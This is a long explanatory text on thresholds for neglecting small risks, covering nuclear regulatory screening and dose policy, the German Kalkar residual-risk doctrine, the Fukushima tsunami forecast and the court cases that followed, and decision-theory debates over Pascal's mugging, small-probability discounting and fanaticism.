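Analysts cannot model every external hazard to a plant, such as a meteorite or a runaway barge, so they screen out the least likely ones. The American engineering societies' standard for risk assessments lets them drop a hazard if a deliberately pessimistic calculation shows that it would damage the core less than once in a million years. NRC reviewers use a stricter figure for dangers near a proposed site, such as an explosion at a neighbouring factory. They generally let the designer ignore a danger if its chance of causing a serious release is less than about one in 10 million per year. They may accept a calculated figure of one in a million if there are good reasons to think that the real chance is lower.

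Reviewers sometimes use a simple rule instead of the calculation. For an airport more than 10 miles away, they consider crashes unlikely enough if the number of flights a year is less than 1,000 times the square of the distance in miles. A plant 12 miles from an airport passes if there are fewer than 144,000 flights a year.

In 1990 the NRC's commissioners noticed that the staff sometimes treated an accident as "credible" even when it was rarer than the one-in-a-million guideline for a large release, and asked them to address the inconsistency. But a cut-off for one hazard has to be lower than the target for the whole plant. If analysts dropped 20 hazards that would each damage the core just under once in a million years, they could omit a total frequency of nearly one in 50,000 a year, a fifth of the American target.

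Screening is most reliable for hazards with plenty of data, such as air crashes. A century of flood records provides little information about a flood that occurs once in 100,000 years, and an analyst who underestimates such a flood may screen it out before anyone examines its effects on the plant.

### Comparing the targets with the record

The International Atomic Energy Agency counts a little over 20,000 reactor-years of operation by the world's power reactors. Three severe core-melt accidents happened in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in about 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting melted reactors instead of accidents gives five, or one in 4,000. Some lists also include four earlier or smaller partial fuel melts, at Fermi 1 near Detroit, Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. With these, the rate rises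 to about one in 2,200.

The same tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima, so it makes more sense to count them as one accident in a statistical test, which gives three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. If core melts happened at random at a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, there would be two on average over that period, and three or more about a third of the time. The three accidents are therefore compatible with the American target. They are also compatible with a frequency more than four times as high, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300.

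The record does count against much lower figures. If the frequency were one in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents would be about one in 900. The estimates for new reactors could still be right, because most of the experience comes from older ones and operators made changes after each accident. But experience will not confirm those estimates soon, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a frequency is no higher than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

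The record of large releases fits the targets less well than the record of core melts does. Chernobyl and Fukushima each released far more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium. At a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such release in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 2 per cent, yet there have been two. Neither plant was designed to meet that target, so the comparison mainly shows how much safer than the historical average a plant must be to meet it.

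### "Below regulatory concern"

Reactors and other users of radioactive material expose people to small doses of radiation even without an accident. In 1985, Congress required the NRC to set up procedures for exempting waste with so little radioactivity that it was "below regulatory concern", the term that the EPA's radiation office preferred to "de minimis". The NRC issued a policy on waste in 1986 and a broader one in July 1990, which also covered consumer products and the reuse of old sites. An activity could qualify for exemption if it gave nobody more than 10 millirems a year, or 1 millirem if it might expose many people. The policy also limited the total dose to the population.

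Supporters argued that the NRC and the companies it regulates could then focus on larger dangers. Americans receive about 300 millirems a year from natural sources, and someone who moves from Washington to Denver adds more than 10 without thinking about it.

The policy looked less modest in terms of cancer risk. The NRC assumed that each rem (1,000 millirems) adds about one in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. On that assumption, 10 millirems a year for 70 years adds about one in 2,900, roughly 350 times the lifetime risk the FDA allows from a drug residue in meat.

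Opponents also objected to the NRC deciding the matter for everyone. The law article *Below Regulatory Concern* reports that Senator George Mitchell told Congress the agency should not be able to "override States' interests" in protecting their residents more strictly. Greenpeace Action (1990) complained that hotel security staff had behaved threateningly at one of the public meetings, in Atlanta.

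The NRC suspended the policy in 1991, and Congress revoked both versions in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The Act also met Mitchell's objection by allowing states to keep regulating the disposal of low-level waste that the NRC might exempt in future. The NRC (1993) then formally withdrew both versions.

Congress rejected a general threshold, but the NRC could still exempt particular materials, and it continues to do so. *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a proposed rule, published that October, that would change how much radioactive material people may own without a licence. Some sources that now need a licence could become exempt.

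### Low doses after the 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, as the EPA usually assumes for carcinogens. The second, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), requires operators to reduce doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. He also told the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", which could have led to an official safe dose.

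The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to set a de minimis threshold for radiation doses. In 2021 it rejected petitions against the linear no-threshold model, finding no convincing evidence of a threshold, as The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reported. It reached the same conclusion in the rule it proposed in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But the proposal would replace ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", with a "graded approach", in which operators must take stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the limit. The basic limits would stay at 5,000 millirems a year for workers and 100 for members of the public.

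Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) gives the main arguments for and against dropping ALARA, the rule that radiation exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared the rule to telling motorists on a 55-mile-an-hour road to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which leaves them guessing whether that means 50 or 25. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists feared that without it, companies would lose their incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

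Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory want a public limit of 500 millirems, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). They argue that studies have generally not found statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirems received slowly. But under the linear model, a dose of 10,000 millirems would add only about half a percentage point to the risk of fatal cancer. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer anyway, so a study could easily miss an increase that small even if the model is right.

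On the linear model, a person who received the full 100 millirems allowed every year for 70 years would have about a one in 290 chance of dying of cancer from it. People who live within a few miles of a nuclear plant receive about 0.1 millirem a year, which implies a risk of one in 290,000. The effect of abolishing ALARA therefore depends on how far doses rise towards the limit. Nieh expects little change at existing plants (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

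The proposal would also loosen some requirements for the radioactive gases and liquids that plants discharge. David Garmon, an NRC official quoted by the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026), said that a new figure of 25 millirems was only a threshold for reporting discharges, and that operators would still have to monitor and record them "down to zero". The rule would still regulate small discharges, though less strictly, whereas the 1990 policy could have exempted some materials from regulation altogether.

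The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC took comments on its own proposal until 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

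## Residual risk and accidents beyond the design basis

A frequency target covers a whole plant, but engineers also need to know which floods, fires and broken pipes to build against. These make up the *design basis*, the set of accidents and natural events that a plant must withstand without releasing dangerous amounts of radioactive material. For each accident in the set, the designer must show that the safety systems would control it even if one of their components failed at the same time.

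The operator has no general duty to build against anything outside the design basis. Suppose regulators accept 6 metres as the highest flood a coastal plant must withstand. The operator must keep a 6-metre flood away from the pumps and generators, but need not work out what a 7-metre flood would do. It might only wet the car park, or it might put every generator under water. Engineers call the second possibility a cliff edge, because a slightly larger event has far worse effects.

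An event can be missing from the design basis because experts judged it too rare, because the records contain nothing like it, or because nobody thought of it. In the other two cases, nobody has decided that the risk is small. American rules require designers to consider the most severe natural events recorded near the site and to add a margin, because the records are short and imprecise.

Regulators have sometimes added requirements after plants were designed. In 1988 the NRC required American plants to prepare for losing both the grid and their emergency generators, which the designers had assumed would not happen. Most plants had to show that they could cope with such a blackout for four or eight hours.

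### Kalkar and "practical reason"

German lawyers use the term *residual risk* for the danger that remains after an operator has taken every required precaution. The leading case concerned a prototype reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, which was to run on plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's 1972 construction permit revoked. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution" in light of existing science and technology. An appeal court doubted that a rule this vague was enough for such a dangerous technology.

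The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The court held that the state must actively protect its citizens' lives from the dangers of nuclear power, but it did not demand absolute safety, because a law excluding every conceivable danger would ignore the limits of human knowledge and forbid almost any use of technology. The state should rely on "practical reason" and may license a plant only if, as far as scientists and engineers can tell, a serious accident is practically impossible. The court considered any remaining uncertainty inescapable and held that all citizens must bear it as part of living in society.

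This standard sets no numerical threshold. The Federal Constitutional Court said that the more serious an accident's consequences would be, the lower its probability must be. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, likewise treats the size of a technical risk as depending on both the probability and the extent of the harm, so even a remote possibility can occasionally count as a danger in law.

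German courts did not always agree on how remote a danger had to be before a reactor's plans could ignore it. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg blocked a reactor at Wyhl because the plans included no concrete shield in case the steel pressure vessel burst. The judges accepted that a burst was extremely unlikely, but thought the consequences would be so terrible that the plans had to guard against it. A court in Würzburg considered the same danger that year and did not require a shield. An appeal court later overturned the Freiburg ruling.

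The Kalkar standard also changes with scientific knowledge. Suppose a regulator ignores any accident with a probability below one in 10 million a year, and analysts put a certain accident at one in 20 million. The operator doesn't have to guard against it, even if an engineer later invents a valve that would prevent it. Under the Kalkar standard, the authorities would have to ask whether current science makes the valve a necessary precaution. If it does and nobody can yet build the valve, they must refuse the licence. The judges thought that putting rigid safety rules in the statute would be a "regression at the expense of safety", because engineers would have less reason to improve on them.

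The Court still expects a plausible account of how a disaster could happen, even when the feared harm is extreme. In 2010 it considered a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, quotes the Court as saying that current science must have "completely ruled out" a disaster of apocalyptic magnitude. But the Court rejected her complaint because she had not given a coherent scientific explanation of the danger.

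### Who decides what everyone must bear

Critics of the Kalkar standard object that "practical reason" in effect means expert judgement. The Court left the executive to decide which risks to accept, and officials rely on scientists and engineers for advice. In its 1985 Wyhl ruling, Germany's highest administrative court largely confined judges to checking that officials had gathered enough information and had not decided arbitrarily. A neighbour who accepted the experts' estimate but thought the risk too high therefore had little chance in court.

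The usual defence is that experts only estimate the risk, while parliament decides whether to accept it. The 1978 judgment made parliament politically responsible for allowing nuclear power and required it to reconsider if new dangers emerged. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament withdrew its acceptance without any new finding about German reactors.

In late 2010 Germany's parliament extended the operating lives of the country's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. Eight months later, after the Fukushima accident, it cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest, the last at the end of 2022. The utilities complained that this was irrational because the residual risk had not changed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants,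 but upheld most of the law. The judges wrote that when an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, the decision to accept the risk depends especially on political judgement and public acceptance. Parliament could therefore respond to a change in how people felt about the risk.

The court required parliament to have weighty reasons for a serious interference with property, based on realistically recognisable dangers and not on fear alone. RWE and Vattenfall were also entitled to relief because the closing dates would prevent them from producing much of the electricity the state had allotted them in 2002.

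The nuclear industry thought Germany had overreacted. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) calls the response "extreme" and complains that officials shut down the first plants without independent advice on their safety. Kersten defends the law as constitutional but notes that an ethics commission supplied the government with reasons to give up nuclear power, while a reactor safety commission's report that German plants were highly robust helped to justify running some of them for another decade.

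The 2016 ruling only partly resolves the critics' objections. Through parliament, voters can reject a risk that experts consider negligible, but if parliament accepts the risk, an individual neighbour still has to live with it.

### The tsunami forecast at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its first permit for the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966. It designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The first four reactors stood 10 metres above sea level, on a bluff that TEPCO had cut down from about 30 metres. By 2009 the company had raised its estimate of the highest tsunami to 6.1 metres and modified the seawater pumps, which stood closer to the shore.

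In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake scientists said that the kind of large earthquake that causes unusually high tsunamis could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. It put the chance over the next 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch. But nobody had recorded such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the panel later graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D.

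TEPCO had to recheck its plants under new earthquake guidelines, and in 2008 a subsidiary applied the forecast to Fukushima. It took a model of the earthquake that caused a devastating tsunami in 1896, moved it south along the trench and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site.

Staff showed the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager, in June. A seawall might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take four years to build. In July Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast before TEPCO committed to building anything. Executives later said they had regarded the 15.7-metre figure as a hypothetical calculation based on a forecast that lacked good evidence. In 2012 TEPCO also admitted that it had been reluctant to prepare for severe accidents because it feared alarming the public and encouraging lawsuits.

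The company could have commissioned the study and taken cheaper precautions in the meantime, such as fitting watertight doors or moving some electrical equipment uphill. It took neither precaution on any significant scale, and it did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator until 7 March 2011.

Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the area around the first four reactors to as much as 15.5 metres above sea level. The water disabled generators, switchboards and batteries, many of them in basements. Without power, the operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three melted down. An air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor, on slightly higher ground, kept running and helped save the fifth and sixth.

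The forecast was uncertain, but the risk it described was not small. A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. A manager who thought the forecast only 10 per cent likely to be right, and assumed no danger if it was wrong, would still have put the risk at about 1 in 5,000 a year. If such a flood would melt a core, that is twice the American target for core damage from all causes combined. The flood risk alone would have met the target only if the manager was at least 95 per cent sure that the forecast was wrong.

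### The court cases

Japanese judges disagreed about whether the forecast was good enough to require action. Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced a criminal trial of Muto, former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata. They were charged with negligence causing death and injury. The victims included 44 people, mostly hospital patients, who died during or after the evacuation.

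The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It held that the warning they had was not reliable enough to require a step as drastic as shutting the plant until it was protected. It noted that other experts doubted the forecast, that regulators had not told TEPCO to act on it, and that the law at the time did not demand absolute safety. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final in March 2025.

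The shareholders' case against former executives, brought on TEPCO's behalf, at first had the opposite result. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, including the three criminal defendants, to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then nearly $100 billion. The court considered the government panel's forecast reliable enough to require precautions. It held that the executives could wait for the civil engineers' study but had to protect the plant in the meantime. It also found that making the main buildings watertight would probably have prevented the disaster, and that TEPCO would have had time to do it.

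The Tokyo High Court reversed this decision in June 2025. It held that the forecast did not give the executives enough reason to foresee such a tsunami. Like the criminal courts, it asked whether the evidence would have justified halting the plant. The shareholders said they would appeal.

The courts reached different results partly because they considered different precautions. A company might reasonably want strong evidence before shutting down six reactors for years, but a C-grade warning of a possible meltdown seems reason enough to install watertight doors. The acquittals do not show that TEPCO was right to leave the plant as it was, because a criminal conviction requires much stronger grounds than an engineer's recommendation to install such doors.

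In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court rejected claims that the government should have forced TEPCO to act. By three votes to one, it found that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably have failed. The real earthquake was far larger than the calculated one, and water came over the eastern side of the site, where a wall designed for the forecast might not have stopped it. The dissenting judge, Mamoru Miura, thought the government should also have required watertight buildings, which could have prevented the accident.

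### Planning for events outside the design basis

After Fukushima, American regulators wanted plants to have some defence against disasters larger than those in the design basis. In 2012 the NRC ordered operators to prepare for an external event that cuts off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. Operators bought portable pumps, generators and hoses under the FLEX programme. The industry also keeps spare equipment in Memphis and Phoenix and aims to deliver it to any plant in the country within 24 hours.

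These measures don't depend on predicting what goes wrong. A portable pump can cool a reactor whether a flood, an earthquake or a tornado has disabled the permanent ones, as long as the pump survives and the crew can connect it in time.

The NRC made most of these requirements permanent in 2019, in its rule on beyond-design-basis events. Its staff had also wanted operators to protect the emergency equipment against new estimates of floods and earthquakes, which at many sites were worse than the original design had assumed. The commissioners removed this requirement by three votes to two. The rule requires reasonable protection only against natural events as severe as those in the original design basis, and the majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant. Jeff Baran, who dissented, called the decision "nonsensical". A flood high enough to overwhelm a plant's permanent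 defences could also reach portable equipment protected only to the same height.

European regulators put more emphasis on the design of new reactors. In 2010 the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association called on designers to "practically eliminate" core-melt accidents that would lead to early or large releases. It defines a large release as one that requires protective measures that the authorities cannot limit in area or time, such as permanently abandoning a town. A 2014 European Union directive requires new plants to be designed with the aim of avoiding both kinds of release. For older plants, it uses the same aim as a guide to which improvements are reasonably practicable.

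An accident counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if experts can be highly confident that it is extremely unlikely. The regulators do not let a designer make this claim merely by calculating a frequency below some cut-off. The designer must also add any further protection that is reasonably practicable. The European Pressurised Reactor, for example, is designed to cope with a melted core as well as to prevent one. It has valves to lower the pressure before molten fuel can burst out of the vessel and damage the containment, and a large chamber below the vessel where the fuel can spread out and cool.

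"Practically eliminated" sounds much like the Kalkar requirement that a serious accident be practically out of the question, and it has a similar weakness, because somebody still has to decide how much confidence is enough. But engineers can inspect a valve or test a cooling system, which gives them more evidence than a bare estimate that the core will not melt.

Japan now sometimes requires a nuclear operator to rule out a danger, however unlikely. Its regulator does not allow important reactor buildings above an active fault, which generally means one that has moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. In 2024 it rejected the restart of the second reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

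### Was the threshold wrong, or the estimate?

Some engineers blame the Fukushima accident on a poor estimate of the tsunami risk, not on the practice of ignoring very rare events. By the government panel's figures, a dangerous tsunami was far too likely to ignore under any of the nuclear targets. TEPCO's estimate had started from one modest wave in a short record, although people had long known of much larger waves farther north along the coast. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely. On this view, regulators should keep the threshold and make operators revise their estimates when new evidence appears.

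People who blame the threshold reply that operators will always get some estimates wrong. If a plant is safe only up to a chosen height, its safety depends on that height being right, and the Supreme Court thought that even a wall built to the most alarming forecast would probably have failed. These critics want a plant to have some protection left when an event exceeds the design basis, so that it does not go straight from safety to meltdown. The German parliament went further and decided to do without nuclear plants.

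The first group better explains TEPCO's decision at Fukushima, because the company had a warning it could have acted on without changing any threshold. But the second group has the better argument about what to build, since watertight rooms and separate power supplies would have helped even if the forecast was too low. At Tokai, farther down the coast, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after the local government revised its tsunami forecast. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, so water got in and disabled the cooling pump for one of the three emergency generators, but the other two generators kept running.

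## Ignoring small probabilities in decision theory

Even with a perfect forecast, TEPCO would have had to decide whether a very unlikely wave was worth building against. Decision theorists study this kind of choice by supposing that a person has a probability for every possible outcome and asking whether that person may treat the smallest probabilities as zero. Under the standard theory they may not, because people should choose the option with the highest expected value. Every possible outcome counts toward that value in proportion to its probability, so a large enough prize or disaster can determine the choice however unlikely it is.

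### The St. Petersburg game

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the St. Petersburg paradox in 1713. In its usual modern form, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chances of winning these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so each prize adds $1 to the expected value. There is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, although the chance of winning more than $1,024 is less than one in 1,000.

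In a letter of 1714 Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of about one in 10,000, which was the chance, according to mortality tables, that a healthy man of 56 would die in the next 24 hours. Buffon observed that such a man does not worry about dying that day, and concluded that nobody need fear or hope for anything less likely. With this cut-off, prizes that need 14 or more tosses drop out and the ticket is worth about $13. Buffon also had a child play the game 2,048 times at half the stakes given here. At full stakes, the average prize would have been just under $10.

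Buffon's reason is less convincing than his result. A one in 10,000 daily risk of death adds up to about 3.6 per cent a year, 36 times the yearly risk that HSE regards as intolerable for workers. A man of 56 may ignore that risk on any given day and still be wise to make a will.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed a different solution in 1738, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy that gave the game its name. He argued that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. If the benefit of money rises with its logarithm, a player with no other wealth should pay only $4 for a ticket. But the expected benefit becomes infinite again if the prizes grow faster, for example if each prize is the square of the one before ($4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on).

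The problem is even harder to explain away when the prizes are not money. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) describes a coin game that creates happy lives instead of paying dollars: two if the game ends on the first toss, four if it ends on the second, and so on. Someone who thinks that every life matters equally cannot reply that the additional lives are worth less.

### Pascal's mugging

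Suppose a stranger demands a man's wallet. When the man refuses, the stranger claims to control nuclear weapons and threatens a strike that would kill five billion people. The man puts the chance that the threat is genuine at one in a billion, so refusing has an expected toll of five deaths. Handing over the wallet costs perhaps £50, so a man who maximises expected value has to hand it over.

He could decide that one in a billion was too high. At one in 100 billion, the expected toll falls to 0.05 deaths. Using the £1.65 million that HSE put on preventing a death, the expected loss from refusing would still be £82,500. The stranger can also raise the stakes, for example by pointing out that a nuclear war might prevent countless future people from being born.

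Philosophers call cases like this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth living as a Christian. One reply is that giving in might be just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. This works only if the probabilities match almost exactly. Barrett considers the same reply to Pascal's original wager and thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the probabilities matched in every case.

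### The discounting rule

*Small-probability discounting* is the modern version of Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal. A person who follows it picks a threshold t, lists the possible outcomes of each option, and removes every outcome with a probability below t. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the person divides each of them by their total. The last step is to calculate expected utility in the usual way, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much it matters to the decision, and to choose the option with the highest result. If outcome i has probability p_i and utility u_i, the value of an option is

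Σ p_i u_i / Σ p_i

where both sums include only outcomes for which p_i is at least t.

The rescaling usually makes little difference. For the shopkeeper who ignored a one in 1,000 chance of burglary, dividing by 0.999 raises the expected loss from £10 to £10.01.

If the man with the wallet uses a threshold of one in a million, he ignores the possibility of a nuclear strike. He treats the probability that nothing happens as 1 instead of 0.999999999. Refusing now has an expected loss of zero and giving in costs £50, so he keeps his wallet. The stranger gains nothing by threatening more people, because the threshold applies only to the probability. In a weaker version of the rule, people may ignore small probabilities but do not have to, so the man could also rationally give in.

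The rule as stated removes outcomes one at a time, so it can remove many outcomes whose combined probability is well above the threshold. Suppose an explosion could kill any number of people from 1 to 1,000, and each exact number has a probability of one in 100,000. A safety officer using Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 would remove all of these outcomes and conclude that nobody could die, although the chance of a fatal explosion is one in 100.

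Many recent versions cut off the tails of the distribution instead. The officer starts from the worst outcome and works inwards, removing outcomes only while their combined probability stays below the threshold. He would ignore the possibility of 992 or more deaths, whose total probability is nine in 100,000, and keep everything from 1 to 991. He would do the same for extremely good outcomes. This version gives the same answer however finely he divides the possibilities, but critics have shown that it too can lead to inconsistent choices.

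In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended discounting small probabilities, which he called "Nicolausian discounting". Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that he did so largely to keep tiny chances of enormous stakes from dominating decisions. Monton argued that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death, because they will give up almost anything for a ticket to the St. Petersburg game or a mugger's promise of a huge reward.

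Monton suggested a threshold of about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. That is two million times smaller than the aviation figure of one in a billion, and it would not let the man ignore the stranger's threat if he thinks it has a one in a billion chance of being genuine. The threshold would also rarely matter for threats to people now alive. At one in two quadrillion, a threat to kill all eight billion of them has an expected toll of 0.000004 deaths, worth less than £7 at HSE's valuation, so an ordinary expected-value calculation would already let the man keep his £50. The threshold makes a difference when far more lives are at stake than the present population, for example when somebody counts all the people who might live in the distant future.

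### A year of life and 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any general policy towards small probabilities has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1 per cent.

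After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket that offers 10^50,000 years of life but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working. The person dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first.

There are three ways out, and Beckstead and Thomas find a serious cost in each:

- *Recklessness* means accepting the last ticket. For any sure payoff, and any probability above zero, there is some finite payoff large enough to make the gamble better.
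- *Timidity* means refusing a trade somewhere along the way. At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity* means accepting that every ticket is better than the one before and denying that the last is better than the first.

Nobody can avoid timidity, recklessness and intransitive betterness all at once. If a person is never timid, some larger payoff always makes up for a small fall in probability, so a series of improvements leads from a sure thing to an arbitrarily small chance of a much larger payoff. If betterness is transitive, that tiny chance is better than the sure thing, which is recklessness. The same argument applies to harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

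Small-probability discounting is timid. With a threshold of one in a million, the dying person accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next because it would take the chance of success just below the threshold. The person has not been cautious, having already swapped a certain year of life for odds of about one in a million. The refused trade also has the same terms as the earlier ones, since each offers ten times as many years for a chance that is 0.1 per cent lower.

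Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call *fanaticism*. For example, Barrett describes a donor who can either pay a malaria charity to save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research into a mythical substance that has one chance in a billion billion of creating a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times that of the charity. A donor who maximises expected value and counts every life equally must fund the research, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing while 1,000 people die.

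### Putting a ceiling on utility

One way to avoid fanaticism without a threshold is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Suppose the utility of x extra years of happy life is x/(x + 100). A hundred years has a utility of 0.5, a million years has about 0.9999, and no lifespan reaches 1. A one in a million chance of any number of years therefore has an expected utility below 0.000001, while one year for certain has about 0.01.

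A person with this utility function would accept the devil's first five trades and then stop, with a 99.5 per cent chance of living 100,000 years. The sixth trade would raise the utility of success only from 0.9990 to 0.9999, too little to make up for the extra risk. Bounded utility is timid too, but this is explained by how little more years add to a life that is already long enough. Bounded utility also gives a finite value to any version of the St. Petersburg game.

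The ceiling is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. The man with the wallet can refuse at odds of one in a billion only if the nuclear strike is less than a billion times as bad as losing £50. If he thinks one death is as bad as losing 10,000 wallets, then five billion deaths must be less than 100,000 times as bad as one. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits on how bad outcomes can be, since further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

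Defenders of bounded utility can reply that value and utility differ. Each death may be equally bad, while a person's attitude to risk still justifies giving later deaths less weight in a decision. Barrett argues that this does not solve the problem, because such a person may also ignore large benefits that are very likely. Suppose the world almost certainly contains ten billion people, but there is one chance in a billion billion that it contains only the person choosing. That person can either add 10^60 happy lives if the world is big or add one if it is small. If ten billion lives already bring utility close enough to its ceiling, bounded utility favours the negligible chance of adding one life over the almost certain gain of 10^60.

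### Background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney looked for a weaker principle that would still help people choose. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. A bet that pays £10 on heads dominates one that pays £9 on tails, although the second pays more if the coin lands tails. Choosing a dominated option seems hard to justify, but ruling out dominated options rarely settles, on its own, a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. Neither a certain £1 nor a 10 per cent chance of £20 dominates the other, because the first gives a better chance of winning at least £1 and the second a better chance of winning at least £20.

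*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) shows that, for people who care about the total value in the world, the option with the higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant when they are uncertain enough about what that total will be whatever they do. A stochastically dominant option gives at least as good a chance of reaching every target, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose that, apart from the choice at hand, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of a million lives. For a target well inside the range, adding one life for certain raises the chance of reaching it by one in a million, while a 10 per cent chance of adding 20 lives raises it by two in a million. The gamble gives the better chance of reaching every such target. This comparison can fail at the edges of the range, so Tarsney's proof requires a background in which extreme totals become gradually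 less likely instead of stopping at a limit.

Extreme long shots do not benefit in the same way, because a gamble cannot raise the chance of reaching a target by more than its own probability of success. If the background range is a trillion lives, Barrett's malaria charity raises the chance of reaching a given target by one in a billion, while the research into the mythical substance raises it by at most one in a billion billion. The donor may therefore choose either. The research would dominate only if the range were more than about a billion trillion lives.

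This gives a kind of cut-off that nobody has to pick, since it depends on how much the safe option would achieve and how uncertain the background is. The drawback is that facts about people the donor cannot help or harm affect which choices are rational. Tarsney concedes that this seems implausible at first.

### Fanatics and moderates

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism can lead to a similar oddity. Suppose a donor is so uncertain about how well people lived in ancient India that a long shot stochastically dominates a safe option. The donor then has to choose the long shot. But a donor who rejects fanaticism may also know that if he learned the true total welfare of those people, he would choose the safe option, whatever the total was. It seems irrational to choose the long shot while knowing that any answer to an irrelevant question would change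 his mind.

In an online discussion of the paper, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one commenter replied that a person with bounded utility need not be in this position. The world's total value affects how close it is to the utility ceiling, so some totals might favour the long shot. Wilkinson saw this as another reason to reject bounded utility, since he does not think ancient history should affect a choice about malaria.

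He also argues that moderates have to rank gambles differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. A moderate might prefer a 1 per cent chance of saving 200 lives to saving one for certain, but prefer saving a million for certain to a 1 per cent chance of saving 200 million. Plenty of people would accept both choices. A moderate who wants to avoid this reversal has to draw a sharp line between probabilities. With a strict threshold of one in a million, for example, it would be better to have a chance of saving one person that is slightly above the threshold than a chance of saving everyone that is slightly below it.

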